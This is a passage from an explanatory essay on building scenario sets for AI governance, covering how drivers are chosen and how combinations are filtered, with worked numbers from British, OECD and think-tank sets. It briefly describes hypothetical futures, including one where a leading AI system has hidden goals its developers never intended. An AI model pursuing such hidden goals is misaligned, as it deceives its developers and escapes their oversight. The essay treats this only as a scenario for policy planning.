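# Designing scenarios for the future of AI governance, and how storylines narrow uncertainty

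## What scenarios are and what a set of them is for

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write several contrasting accounts of what might happen, then ask how a decision would turn out in each. Military analysts developed the method during the Cold War, oil companies adopted it around 1970, and governments now use it to plan for artificial intelligence.

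Suppose an official must decide this year whether to set up a licensing authority for the most capable AI systems. Passing the law and hiring the staff will take about two years. The authority will have little to do if AI progress stops, and it may come too late if progress speeds up, so the official wants to know how fast AI will advance by 2030. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) judge four scenarios plausible. Progress could stall, slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate until AI systems match or surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They assign no probabilities, and the experts they consulted had low confidence in their own ability to predict the pace. Their evidence runs to October 2025, and AI systems have since passed the level at which progress stops in the first scenario. A stall today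 would leave AI more capable than that scenario describes, but this changes the official's problem only a little.

### The terms

A *scenario* is a plausible, internally consistent account of one possible future, which need not be the most likely one. A *scenario set* is the few scenarios that a team presents together to represent the range of what could happen. Each scenario has an end state, such as AI systems carrying out month-long professional projects in 2030, and a *storyline*, the causal account of how the world gets there from the present.

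A scenario can get the end state right and the storyline wrong. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, describe a program that generates scenarios from a model of a subject. They ran it in retrospect on shipping through the Suez Canal, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. One of its scenarios ends with the canal open and container ships sailing round Africa anyway, which is what happened from mid-December 2023. In the scenario, the ships divert because of a blockage, which the authorities later clear, but the real cause was a series of attacks on ships in the Red Sea. A manufacturer who used that scenario to prepare would have benefited from stocking up on parts, but a government that bought salvage tugs to clear the canal would not have benefited from them.

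A *driver* is a factor that helps decide which future comes about, and its *states* are the values it can take. For the official, the pace of AI progress is a driver with four states. Suppose two other drivers also matter for licensing. One is who can get hold of the most capable models (a few firms, or anyone, because developers publish them), and the other is whether governments share the results of safety tests (they do, or they don't). The *scenario space* is all combinations of the states of the chosen drivers, here 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. It grows quickly as the number of drivers increases. For example, Abdelwahed and colleagues ask which of six countries will be at war with one another. Six countries make 15 pairs, each either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The researchers note that a scenario workshop usually produces three to five narratives.

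*Deep uncertainty* means that people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on how the system works. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. The official faces all three. There are no agreed odds for the four courses. Hobbs and colleagues report that experts disagree about how the system works. Some think that current AI relies mostly on sophisticated memorisation, in which case adding more computing power may soon stop improving it, and others dispute that. Colleagues in the finance and labour ministries may also disagree about whether the same 2030 is a good one. An insurer's position is easier because, although it does not know which houses will burn, its records give a fair idea of how many will.

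### Forecasts, desired futures and wargames

A forecast is a statement of what will probably happen. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985), an economist who had directed scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their users learn to trust them in calm years and are harmed when conditions change sharply. Wack's example is the American economy in 1982. A few months before the year began, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was growth of 2.1 per cent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent.

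Forecasts are still useful. Wack called part of the future predetermined, because the events have already happened and only their consequences are still to come. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, the flood will predictably reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later. For the official, data centres already under construction may be a rough equivalent. A good scenario set treats such things as fixed and varies the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts as raw material for scenarios by asking conditional questions, such as how a timeline would shift under a different level of investment. A planner should not build everything around the single most likely forecast, because planning under deep uncertainty "has to carry the spread", according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis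 Preparedness* (2026).

The Dutch public health institute RIVM, in its guide to foresight studies, separates cognitive uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how things will develop, from normative uncertainty, which comes from people's different values. The scenarios discussed here deal with cognitive uncertainty, whereas a plan for a desired future starts from what people want. An official who writes that by 2030 a well-staffed authority keeps every dangerous model in check has described a target, and a future in which a policy has already succeeded is useless for testing that policy. The British government's own set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), leaves out British policy interventions for this reason. But Spaniol and Rowland (2018) point out in *Defining scenario* that the French school known as *la prospective* works from preferred futures.

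In a wargame, people take the roles of the actors, and their moves produce the events. An umpire rules on which moves are possible. The players often begin from a scenario written beforehand. The official might use a game to find out how AI firms would try to get round a licence requirement, which is hard to work out alone. But each game follows a single path, which depends a good deal on who is playing.

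### From Kahn to Shell

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre, where it meant an outline of the plot with instructions for the stage crew. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, borrowed it after the Second World War for his stories of how conflicts might start and escalate. According to one account repeated by Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making up a story more than forecasting. Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave the standard definition in 1967: a scenario is a hypothetical sequence of events, constructed to focus attention on causal processes and decision points. Critics complained that such stories were paranoid or divorced from reality. Kahn replied in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* that a scenario is not a predictive device. He valued plausibility, but thought that an analyst who considers only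 the most probable behaviour will miss a great deal, because events often unfold in ways that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

Shell learned the method from Kahn. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the company's scenario archives, dates the contact to 1967, when Wack and his colleague Ted Newland joined an exercise Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, the research centre he had founded. At the time, Shell's computerised planning system covered the next six years and, in effect, extended existing trends.

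According to Wack, the first attempts went badly. A trial in France combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the French oil regime, into four scenarios, but managers drew only obvious and conflicting conclusions from them. The next set, for the whole group, also had four scenarios. The first continued existing trends. In the second, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take after 1975, when the Teheran agreement on oil revenues was due for renegotiation. The third assumed economic growth at half the expected rate, and the fourth assumed a shift from oil to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but top management could not use them.

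Wack's team then asked what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would soon be shrinking, so it had reason to favour higher prices over higher output. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil left in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. No producer had both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so none had a motive to pump as much oil as everyone's demand forecasts required.

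In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family a disruption of oil supply arrives with the 1975 renegotiation, and the three versions differ in the response: private enterprise copes, governments step in, or neither does and an energy crisis follows. In the B family there is somehow enough oil. The planners did not believe in the B family. They wrote it to show managers what their existing outlook required. One version, which they called the "three miracles", needed 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia alone. It also needed large new finds in every oil province at once, when Shell's own explorers gave each province a 30 per cent chance. (With only three provinces and independent chances, that would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.)

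The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, about two years before the date given in the A family of scenarios. By then Shell had a further set, which treated the disruption as certain. The set kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption was delayed by 5 and 15 years, to measure how much the company would regret preparing for a shock that did not come.

This episode made the method's reputation, but the story should be treated with some caution. The editors who introduced Wack's 1985 article wrote that Shell's management was prepared for the crisis, "if not the timing", but Wack himself reported that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* treats the later legend of foresight as largely a product of management literature, much of it by Wack and people close to him. It also documents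 that Shell took the scenarios to the British and American governments to warn about OPEC, the cartel of producing countries, so a company with a great deal at stake was choosing which futures its regulators would think about. Defenders of the practice tend not to rest their case on foresight. Harvard Business Review (2013), looking back at Shell's work, held that it "has never really been about predicting the future". Wack came to think that his real target was the picture of the world in managers' heads, which is a respectable aim but much harder to check than a forecast.

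### Testing one scenario, and testing a set

Practitioners broadly agree on what makes a single scenario good. Abdelwahed and colleagues collect four tests from the literature. A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It is internally consistent if its parts can all be true together. An official who wrote a scenario in which AI progress stalls in 2027 and AI systems run most of the economy's research by 2029 would have to explain how both could happen. A scenario is relevant if it bears on the decision at hand, so a story about AI in film-making does not help with a decision about licensing. It is challenging if it goes against what the organisation already expects.

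A further test applies only to the set, whose members must be *differentiated*, meaning that they differ in structure and are not variations on one base case. This test seems to get less attention than the others. Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 published definitions of "scenario" and counted the most frequent words in them. Words about the future and the outside world made up 45 per cent of the total, words about the qualities of a good scenario 34 per cent, and words about sets 21 per cent. Words about members being different from one another accounted for only 23 of the 378 mentions. Word counts are crude evidence, but people who define scenarios individually may also check them that way.

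A set of scenarios can fail even when each scenario passes on its own. Suppose the official commissions four scenarios, one for each pace of AI progress, and in all four a few firms hold the most capable models and governments keep their test results to themselves. Each story is plausible, consistent, relevant and, for somebody, challenging. Licensing looks workable in all of them because there are only a few firms to license, so the official concludes that the policy is safe whatever happens. Yet in 8 of the 16 combinations, none of which are in the set, anyone can get the models, and licensing a few firms would miss many of the people who use them. The policy looks robust only because a few firms hold the models in all four scenarios, and a reader who checked the scenarios one by one would find nothing wrong.

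Shell's first group-wide set had this kind of flaw. All four scenarios assumed that the producers' tax take would rise at the 1975 renegotiation, and the A family of scenarios from 1972 kept the same date. Wack attributed the first set's failure to its giving managers raw uncertainties and no means of judging them, but the shared assumption may also have contributed.

The official's four scenarios also lie along a single line from slow to fast. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, an article on Wack's ideas, reports his warning that managers turn such sets back into a single forecast, either by picking the middle of three scenarios as the most likely or by splitting the difference between an optimistic and a pessimistic one. Wack preferred three scenarios, two of them different worlds and the third a continuation of current thinking, included to show how fragile that thinking was. Hobbs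 and colleagues partly avoid the problem by adding eight variants to their four courses, among them an AI confined to digital work, so that the kind of ability varies as well as the amount.

Counting scenarios does not show how likely an outcome is either. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), observed that any one specific scenario has an infinitesimal probability because there are infinitely many possible futures, although it can stand for a cluster of similar ones. A set of scenarios cannot yield an objective probability distribution. If three of the official's four scenarios end badly, that reflects which endings the authors chose to write and does not make the chance of a bad end 75 per cent.

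A scenario set is a small sample from a large space, and its authors pick the sample by hand. The official therefore can't calculate how far off it may be, the way a pollster who draws names at random can. Even the 16 combinations include only what the three chosen drivers allow. Kahn conceded early on that scenarios "may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on". A team can lose possibilities when it chooses its drivers or rules out combinations, and it loses more when it explains each storyline by a single cause. A vivid narrative, such as the long *AI 2027* (2025), can make readers overlook other possibilities. At each step, it matters what the sample leaves out and whether the person who has to use it would notice.

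## Choosing drivers and combining them into candidate futures

The official deciding on a licensing authority had three drivers and 16 combinations. Choosing those drivers narrowed the scenarios considerably before anyone wrote them, because they would deliberately vary nothing else. *The Futures Toolkit*, the British government's manual for this kind of work, gives the usual procedure. Participants list the factors that might bring about change, phrase each one clearly, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and build scenarios from the few that rank high on both.

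### Listing and ranking the factors

Standard headings (political, economic, social, technological, legal, environmental) help a group notice that it has forgotten a whole area. They help less with factors that nobody in the room knows about, so the manual suggests inviting outsiders or starting from a list researched beforehand. Large expert groups have the opposite problem of too many items to choose from. A meeting summary from the OECD (2024) records that its expert group on AI futures, which had grown to more than 65 members, had identified 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and was picking the ten most important of each. Most of these are consequences of AI or responses to it, so a scenario team would still have to ask what drives them.

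The group ranks the factors by placing each one on a chart with importance on one axis and uncertainty on the other. Important factors with a fairly certain outcome need action now and belong in every scenario. Important factors with an uncertain outcome, which planners call critical uncertainties, become the drivers. Unimportant but uncertain factors are worth watching, and the group can ignore the rest. *2x2 Uncertainty*, a short guide from the arts and research network FoAM, suggests scoring importance and uncertainty from 1 to 10.

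Averaging such scores can hide a disagreement. Suppose eight of the official's colleagues score the theft of AI models for importance. Four give it 10 and four give it 2, so it averages 6 and ranks below the sharing of safety tests, which everyone scores at 7. The group drops theft, although half its members think nothing matters more. A split like that is a sign of deep uncertainty, which seems a better reason to keep a factor than to drop it.

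Judgements of certainty also go out of date. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), drawn up in 2023, treats several developments as certain enough to form part of the background to all five scenarios. One is that a few companies will probably stay at or near the frontier, the level of the most capable models. In its June 2026 update, the office still expects the frontier to remain concentrated, but one of the new scenarios has many companies and countries competing there.

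### Defining a driver so that one can tell what happened

*The Futures Toolkit* recommends naming a driver "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy", because only the longer phrase describes something that might not happen. If people will consult a set of scenarios for several years, its drivers should be defined more strictly still, so that two people who disagree about AI can agree in 2030 on which state each driver ended up in.

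The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote definitions of this kind for a set of scenarios it built between August 2024 and April 2025. Its driver "powerful open-weight models" is true if anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model without its developer. The Centre estimates that the largest training run of 2024 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, just under half the threshold. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" needs at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, and a binding restriction on developing models above some threshold. A "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors.

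With definitions this exact, a team can see when a question has been settled. The Centre considered but did not use the factor "quick AI uptake", which it defined as more than a billion people using AI every week. According to the Government Office for Science, ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so a team starting today would hardly treat this as uncertain.

Even a definition that includes a number isn't always testable. The Centre counts AI research as automated if AI agents could speed up the whole process at least threefold, even if no company uses them that way. Outsiders would find it hard to detect an ability that nobody uses. The Centre also counts guardrails against misuse as sufficient only if they prevent, among other things, AI-driven persuasion that changes election outcomes by more than 3 per cent. To check that, someone would have to work out how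 people would have voted without the persuasion.

The British drivers of 2023 have a different weakness. Each extreme bundles several claims together. At the "controlled access" end of one driver, big technology companies own most systems, users reach them through the companies' servers, every model takes heavy investment and a lot of computing power, and data and chips are scarce. At the "open access" end, start-ups and open-source developers do more, and models are cheap to build. A developer that spends heavily on a model and then gives it away belongs at both ends. The 2026 update moved the scarcity of inputs to another driver, which helps, but some bundling remains. One of the new scenarios has the lowest possible score for distribution, which is defined partly by high costs that keep the public away from the leading systems. In that scenario, two American firms dominate the market,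 but AI is affordable for most purposes.

### The two-axis method

In the two-axis method, a team chooses two critical uncertainties, defines opposite extremes for each, crosses them to form a grid of four quadrants, and writes a scenario for each quadrant. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) complains that consultants use this method by default and that most do not know of the two dozen or more alternatives. It credits the grid to Wack at Shell, which is a little odd because his French trial of such a grid was one of his failures.

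The method is popular because eight to twelve people can complete the workshop in four or five hours, and everyone can see how the scenarios relate to one another. FoAM warns that participants struggle to keep more than two dimensions in mind.

The OECD's Global Strategy Group met in October 2024 to discuss the future of global AI governance, with business and trade union representatives joining governments. A set of scenarios structured the discussion (OECD, 2024), and scenarios from the expert group on AI futures were a key input (OECD, 2025). The scenarios discussed were "guided by, but not limited to" a grid with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. Each axis measures how far the global governance system prioritises that aim. In the ideal scenario, the system achieves both aims and trustworthy AI benefits everyone. In two suboptimal scenarios, it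 pursues one aim at the expense of the other, and in the worst case it achieves neither.

Both of the OECD's axes run from bad to good, so the four scenarios are already ranked. *The Futures Toolkit* advises that the ends of an axis need not be positive or negative. The official's driver of who can get the most capable models is more useful because both ends have drawbacks, with a few firms holding a great deal of power at one end and nobody able to control who uses the models at the other. The official also could not use the ideal quadrant to test a licensing authority, because it is a desired future. The grid may still have met the meeting's need to get governments talking about their priorities.

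The pace of AI progress is not one of the two axes. The effects of AI on jobs and productivity, market competition and shifts in global power are "cross-cutting sub-themes", which the participants discussed in every scenario but did not vary independently. If market power can be either concentrated or dispersed, combining it with the two axes gives eight futures, but the grid has only four quadrants. Whoever writes a quadrant therefore has to choose one version, and a reader who finds safe AI alongside concentrated markets cannot tell whether one requires the other or the writer simply put them together.

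The same thing would happen to the official's 16 combinations on a grid of pace against access. The extremes of pace are a stall and an acceleration, so the two middle courses drop out, which removes 8 combinations. The remaining 8 fall into four quadrants, each containing one where governments share the results of safety tests and one where they don't. Each quadrant gets one story, so 4 of the 16 are left. Losing the middle courses is awkward, since one of them is that progress continues at its recent rate. One member of the OECD's expert group argued for more "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically and the rest stay where they are. For instance, language models might advance a long way and still make things up. FoAM finds that the grid tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present and rarely any radical break.

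Teams often try to keep more of the uncertainties on their list by combining several into one axis. *The Futures Toolkit* gives an example from a British project on how society might change by 2050 as the country cuts its emissions. One axis, growth and technical progress, combines three uncertainties: productivity, the relative cost of low-carbon and high-carbon transport, and investment in energy-efficient housing. The other axis, social cohesion and trust in institutions, combines three more. Six uncertainties with two extremes each have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but the grid keeps only the four in which the three uncertainties on each axis move together. It leaves out, for example, a future in which productivity booms but the cheapest transport still burns oil.

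Practitioners also differ over what the axes are for. In theory, the axes give people with different views a shared structure. *Practicing the scenario-axes technique* reports on two years of observing professional futurists at a Dutch planning institute. The researchers found three uses side by side, with the axes serving as a backbone, scaffolding or a foundation. Anyone judging a finished set of scenarios might therefore ask whether its authors stayed within their grid. The OECD's wording suggests that its authors felt free to go outside theirs.

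### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis starts from the same ranked list but keeps more of the drivers. The team gives each driver a set of states, lists every combination of one state per driver, and removes the combinations whose states cannot coexist. Ritchey (2022) points out in *General Morphological Analysis* that a two-dimensional typology is a small morphological model. The two-axis grid is thus the special case with two drivers, two states each, and no combinations removed.

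Seven drivers with six states each give 6⁷ = 279,936 combinations, far too many to read. Ritchey's solution is to compare states in pairs and judge whether both could be true in the same world. Seven drivers form 21 pairs, and each pair of drivers has 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of states, so the team makes 21 × 36 = 756 judgements. Rejecting a pair of states removes every combination that contains it. Ritchey reports that the procedure typically eliminates 90 or even 99 per cent of the total. It tests only whether two states are compatible, whereas cross-impact balance also involves scoring how strongly each state influences the others.

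Analysts can reject a pair of states for three reasons: the states contradict each other logically, they are very unlikely to occur together in practice, or the analysts have a normative reason to leave the pair out. Ritchey insists that analysts use normative exclusions with care and label them clearly. He also asks them to stay open to combinations that look impossible or weird at first, since some of these turn out to be discoveries. Checking pairs also exposes vague definitions, because analysts cannot judge whether two states are compatible without knowing what they mean.

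This filtering is in some tension with the usual advice on choosing drivers. *The Futures Toolkit* recommends two axes that are independent of each other, and the Centre for Future Generations looked for drivers with as little causal connection as possible. If drivers were completely independent, every combination could occur and there would be nothing to filter. In practice, a team removes the worst overlaps when it chooses the drivers and handles the rest when it strikes out combinations.

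### The British sets of 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis. Its 2023 team identified 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five drivers: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. It then wrote two extreme outcomes for each driver. For capability, one extreme was gradual improvement in systems that respond when a person asks, and the other was an early artificial general intelligence that sets its own goals and improves itself. The office admits that such extremes are "an unrealistically binary simplification", but it used them to keep the number of scenarios manageable and put the detail back afterwards.

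Five drivers with two extremes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each extreme against all the others and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, which helped the team choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

- In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, developers release very capable open-source models, and misuse and accidents do serious harm.
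- In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, technology firms control capable but narrow systems that start to replace workers, and the public turns against them.
- In *AI "Wild West"*, many different actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and tools for malicious use spread.
- In *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, very capable general systems are quickly becoming part of the economy, and one of them may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully.
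- In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slower than many people expected and investors lose interest.

Grouping the 27 original factors into five drivers eliminated far more combinations than the pair testing that then cut the number from 32 to 13. If each factor had two states, there would be 2²⁷ combinations, about 134 million, and the grouping reduced these to 32. The chapter on method does not list the pairs that failed, so readers cannot check the 19 combinations the office rejected.

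The Government Office for Science also deliberately left out any future that was largely benign, for reasons unrelated to coherence. Most of its experts thought that a good outcome would need government action, and the scenarios contain no new British policy. The office adds that leaving out better futures does not make them implausible, so the five scenarios do not cover the full range of plausible futures.

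The 2026 update has six drivers. Reviewers had objected that the old AI use driver mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs, so the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a separate driver. It also replaced the two extremes with scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how each of the five new scenarios scores.

| Driver | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
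|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. AI causes little disruption in Slow Burn, while in Open Frontier freely available models, which criminals and hostile states use, nearly catch up with the best closed ones. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. Humans stay involved in most work in Augmented Growth, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, companies replace office workers on a large scale, and the profits mostly go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system has hidden goals that its developers never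 intended.

Making labour displacement a separate driver was an improvement, because a single driver for use and jobs could not have shown the difference in displacement between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The two scenarios have the same capability score and are only one point apart on adoption, but they score 2 and 4 on displacement. Scores of 1 and 5 mark the ends of the range that the office thinks plausible by 2030, so even a 1 on capability means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

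Six drivers with five states each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Using only the two extremes of each driver would give 2⁶ = 64, and the final set has five scenarios either way. Most of the 15,625 are nearly the same as their neighbours, and the scales are too loose to separate them because the office describes only the two ends for most drivers. Slow Burn, for example, has a 4 for security in its heading and about 5 in the description of its chart, and the story would be the same with either score. The finer scale allows a middle score on a driver such as cooperation, but it doesn't widen the range of scenarios in the set.

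The Government Office for Science says the update follows the 2023 method, but the update's methods chapter reports no new shortlist or vote. The office attributes the five scenarios to research, expert workshops and peer review. It says it added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The addition corrects the gloom of the earlier set, but it is also a decision about what readers should see, which no consistency test could have produced.

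### From 512 combinations to ten stories

The Centre for Future Generations published more of its working than the British office did, so we can reconstruct how it chose its factors. It began with 25 and kept nine. It set some aside as upstream, meaning that they matter mainly through their effect on other factors on the list. These included a conflict over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, and a public backlash in which more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress completely. The backlash counted as upstream because it acts by slowing development or making a treaty more likely. Other factors were downstream, such as a rise in American unemployment of at least 5 percentage points due to AI, which depends largely on how autonomous the systems are.

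Dropping an upstream factor keeps the list tidy but removes a cause. Two worlds without a treaty look the same on the nine remaining parameters even if the public is furious in one and contented in the other. The official would want to know which of these worlds the licensing authority would open in.

All nine parameters are yes-or-no questions:

- *Useful agents*: can AI agents reliably carry out common work tasks of more than five steps?
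- *Automated research*: could they speed up AI research at least threefold?
- *Guardrails*: are the safeguards good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
- *Alignment*: does anyone know how to make AI systems share their developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work?
- *Narrow American lead*: is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
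- *Front-runner*: is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- *Open weights*: can anyone download a very powerful model?
- *Rivalry*: have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage?
- *Agreement*: is there a binding international agreement that restricts development?

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 sets of answers. The Centre looked at pairs and triplets of parameters and gives four examples of what it excluded.

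| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason |
|---|---|
| Rivalry without automated research | Governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without the gains from automated research |
| A front-runner and a narrow American lead, without an agreement | The two cannot both be true while companies lead development |
| Neither automated research nor alignment | Alignment matters less when AI is less capable |
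| Open weights without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy |

The number of survivors is easy to calculate by hand because the nine parameters fall into four independent groups.

1. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have 8 combinations. If research is automated, all 4 combinations of the other two are allowed. If it isn't, alignment must be solved and rivalry absent, which leaves 1. That makes 5.
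2. Front-runner, narrow lead and agreement have 8 combinations, of which 1 is excluded, leaving 7.
3. Open weights and guardrails have 4 combinations, of which 1 is excluded, leaving 3.
4. Useful agents appear in none of the exclusions, so both answers remain.

The four exclusions leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 of the 512 combinations, a reduction of 59 per cent. The British team's reduction from 32 to 13 was also 59 per cent. Both are well short of the 90 per cent or more that Ritchey calls typical, so the remaining combinations had to be narrowed by judgement.

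The first two rows of the table exclude combinations based on what could happen, and the other two based on what is worth a reader's time. The first two rows alone leave 6 combinations in the first group and all 4 in the third, so 6 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 336 remain. The other two rows remove another 126. The Centre says that powerful open-weight models could exist without large-scale misuse, but that it dropped this future because misuse matters more for policy and it wanted fewer scenarios. That is a legitimate choice, and the Centre deserves credit for stating it. But someone who uses the scenarios to decide whether to restrict open-weight models will find a case for restriction and no future in which restriction was unnecessary.

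The Centre's page also codes this exclusion the wrong way round. It lists the pair as open weights "1" and guardrails "0". By its own definitions, a 0 for guardrails means that they fail to prevent large-scale misuse, so the code removes exactly the futures that the Centre wanted to keep. The count is 210 either way, because striking out any one of the four combinations leaves three, but a different 210 survive. (Strictly speaking, the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, so neither code quite captures the misuse of open ones.)

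Even the exclusions based on plausibility are debatable. A government might launch a huge project because it hopes to automate AI research before its rival does, in which case the rivalry would come first. Excluding futures with both a front-runner and a narrow American lead makes sense if the front-runner is American, since a developer that is a year ahead of everyone is a year ahead of China. (The Centre's explanation describes the narrow lead as *at least* a year, which contradicts its own definition and would make the two compatible.) But if the front-runner is Chinese, the leading American developer is not a year ahead of it, so the answer to the question about a narrow lead has to be yes. The rule therefore excludes every future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead and there is no international agreement, which the Centre does not mention.

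The filter also shifts the set toward futures with automated research. Before any exclusions, research is automated in 256 combinations and not in the other 256. The two plausibility rules leave 224 with automated research and 112 without, and the relevance rules reduce these to 168 and 42. These counts don't measure probability, but a team that sampled evenly from the remaining combinations would write four futures with automated research for every one without. In all 42 combinations without it, someone has solved alignment, because the Centre excluded those with neither automated research nor a solution to alignment. The world had neither when the Centre was writing.

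The Centre grouped the 210 combinations by similarity and asked which groups were "must-haves", rather than sampling evenly. It says that it had no fixed number in mind but also that it aimed for ten at most, and it ended up with ten narratives. One of the must-haves was an escalating contest between the United States and China, with automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. If rivalry counts as part of the definition, 12 of the 210 combinations fit (two answers on useful agents × two on alignment × three combinations of open weights and guardrails). Alignment is solved in six of these and unsolved in the other six. The Centre asked whether such differences would change a story's relevance to decisions, and folded them into other scenarios if it thought not.

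The Centre wrote the drafts year by year. Twenty outside experts commented on them, and some of their comments changed the scenarios. The first draft of the arms race scenario ended in open conflict, but reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the final version has both endings.

The five core scenarios in the published set are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. Progress is relatively slow in the first two, so the set does not keep the four-to-one ratio. Plateau also comes close to the future that the Centre had excluded. In one of its endings, free models are everywhere and companies keep cybercrime under control, but AI has stalled by then and the models developers give away are mostly old or small. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the page where most readers will first see the scenarios, introduces them using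 two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. It refers readers to the method page for the other factors.

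## Checking which combinations hold together

Morphological analysis, the pair-by-pair filter behind the British sets, records only whether two states can coexist. Many of the relations that matter for AI governance are less strict. Rivalry between the United States and China probably makes a binding agreement on AI harder to reach, but not impossible, and fast progress might frighten both governments into signing. Cross-impact balance expresses such influences as numbers, adds them up, and keeps the combinations whose states support one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published the method in 2006, and ZIRIUS's Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab at the University of Stuttgart maintains software for it.

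### Scoring the influences

The team chooses drivers and states as before, then fills in a table called the cross-impact matrix, which records how the state in each row directly influences the state in each column. Lloyd and Schweizer (2013), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, give the question that experts answer for each cell. If you know only that one driver is in a certain state, is its direct influence a reason to expect a given state of another driver, or a reason not to? A positive score means the first state promotes the second, a negative score means the first hinders the second, and zero means no direct influence. A common scale runs from −3 to +3. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the scores can come from published research, consulting experts or the analysts' own estimates.

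Experts should score only the direct effect of one factor on another. If rivalry speeds up AI, and faster AI then makes governments want a treaty, the effect of speed on the treaty has its own cell. An expert who also includes that effect when scoring rivalry's influence on the treaty counts it twice.

Suppose the official with the licensing decision wants to know which international settings the authority might face. There are three drivers with two states each: AI progress (fast or slow), rivalry between the leading powers (high or low), and an international agreement restricting development (binding or none). When a driver has only two states, only the difference between the two states' scores matters, so one net figure is enough. If a binding agreement scores −1 for fast progress and +1 for slow progress, its net push towards fast progress is −2. The numbers below are invented.

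| Influence of | Towards fast progress | Towards high rivalry | Towards a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | | −1 | 0 |
| High rivalry | +1 | | −2 |
| Low rivalry | −1 | | +1 |
| Binding agreement | −2 | −2 | |
| No agreement | +1 | +1 | |

### The consistency rule

Call a combination *z*, and let *zᵢ* be the state of driver *i* in it. C is the score in the matrix for the influence of one state on another. The total score of state *l* of driver *j* is then

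θⱼ(l) = Σ C(zᵢ → l), summed over every driver i except j.

The combination is consistent if

θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every driver j and every state l of that driver.

A combination holds together if each driver's chosen state scores at least as high as its alternatives, given the states of all the other drivers. With net figures, the total push towards fast progress must be zero or more if progress is fast, and zero or less if it is slow. The same rule applies to the other two drivers.

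In the race scenario, progress is fast, rivalry is high and there is no agreement. High rivalry and the lack of an agreement each add 1 to the push towards fast progress, for a total of +2. The push towards high rivalry is 2 + 1 = +3. The push towards a binding agreement is −2 + 1 = −1, which favours having no agreement. All three sums fit the scenario, so it is consistent. The table gives these sums for all eight combinations.

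| Progress | Rivalry | Agreement | Push to fast | Push to high | Push to binding | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | High | None | +2 | +3 | −1 | 0 |
| Slow | Low | Binding | −3 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
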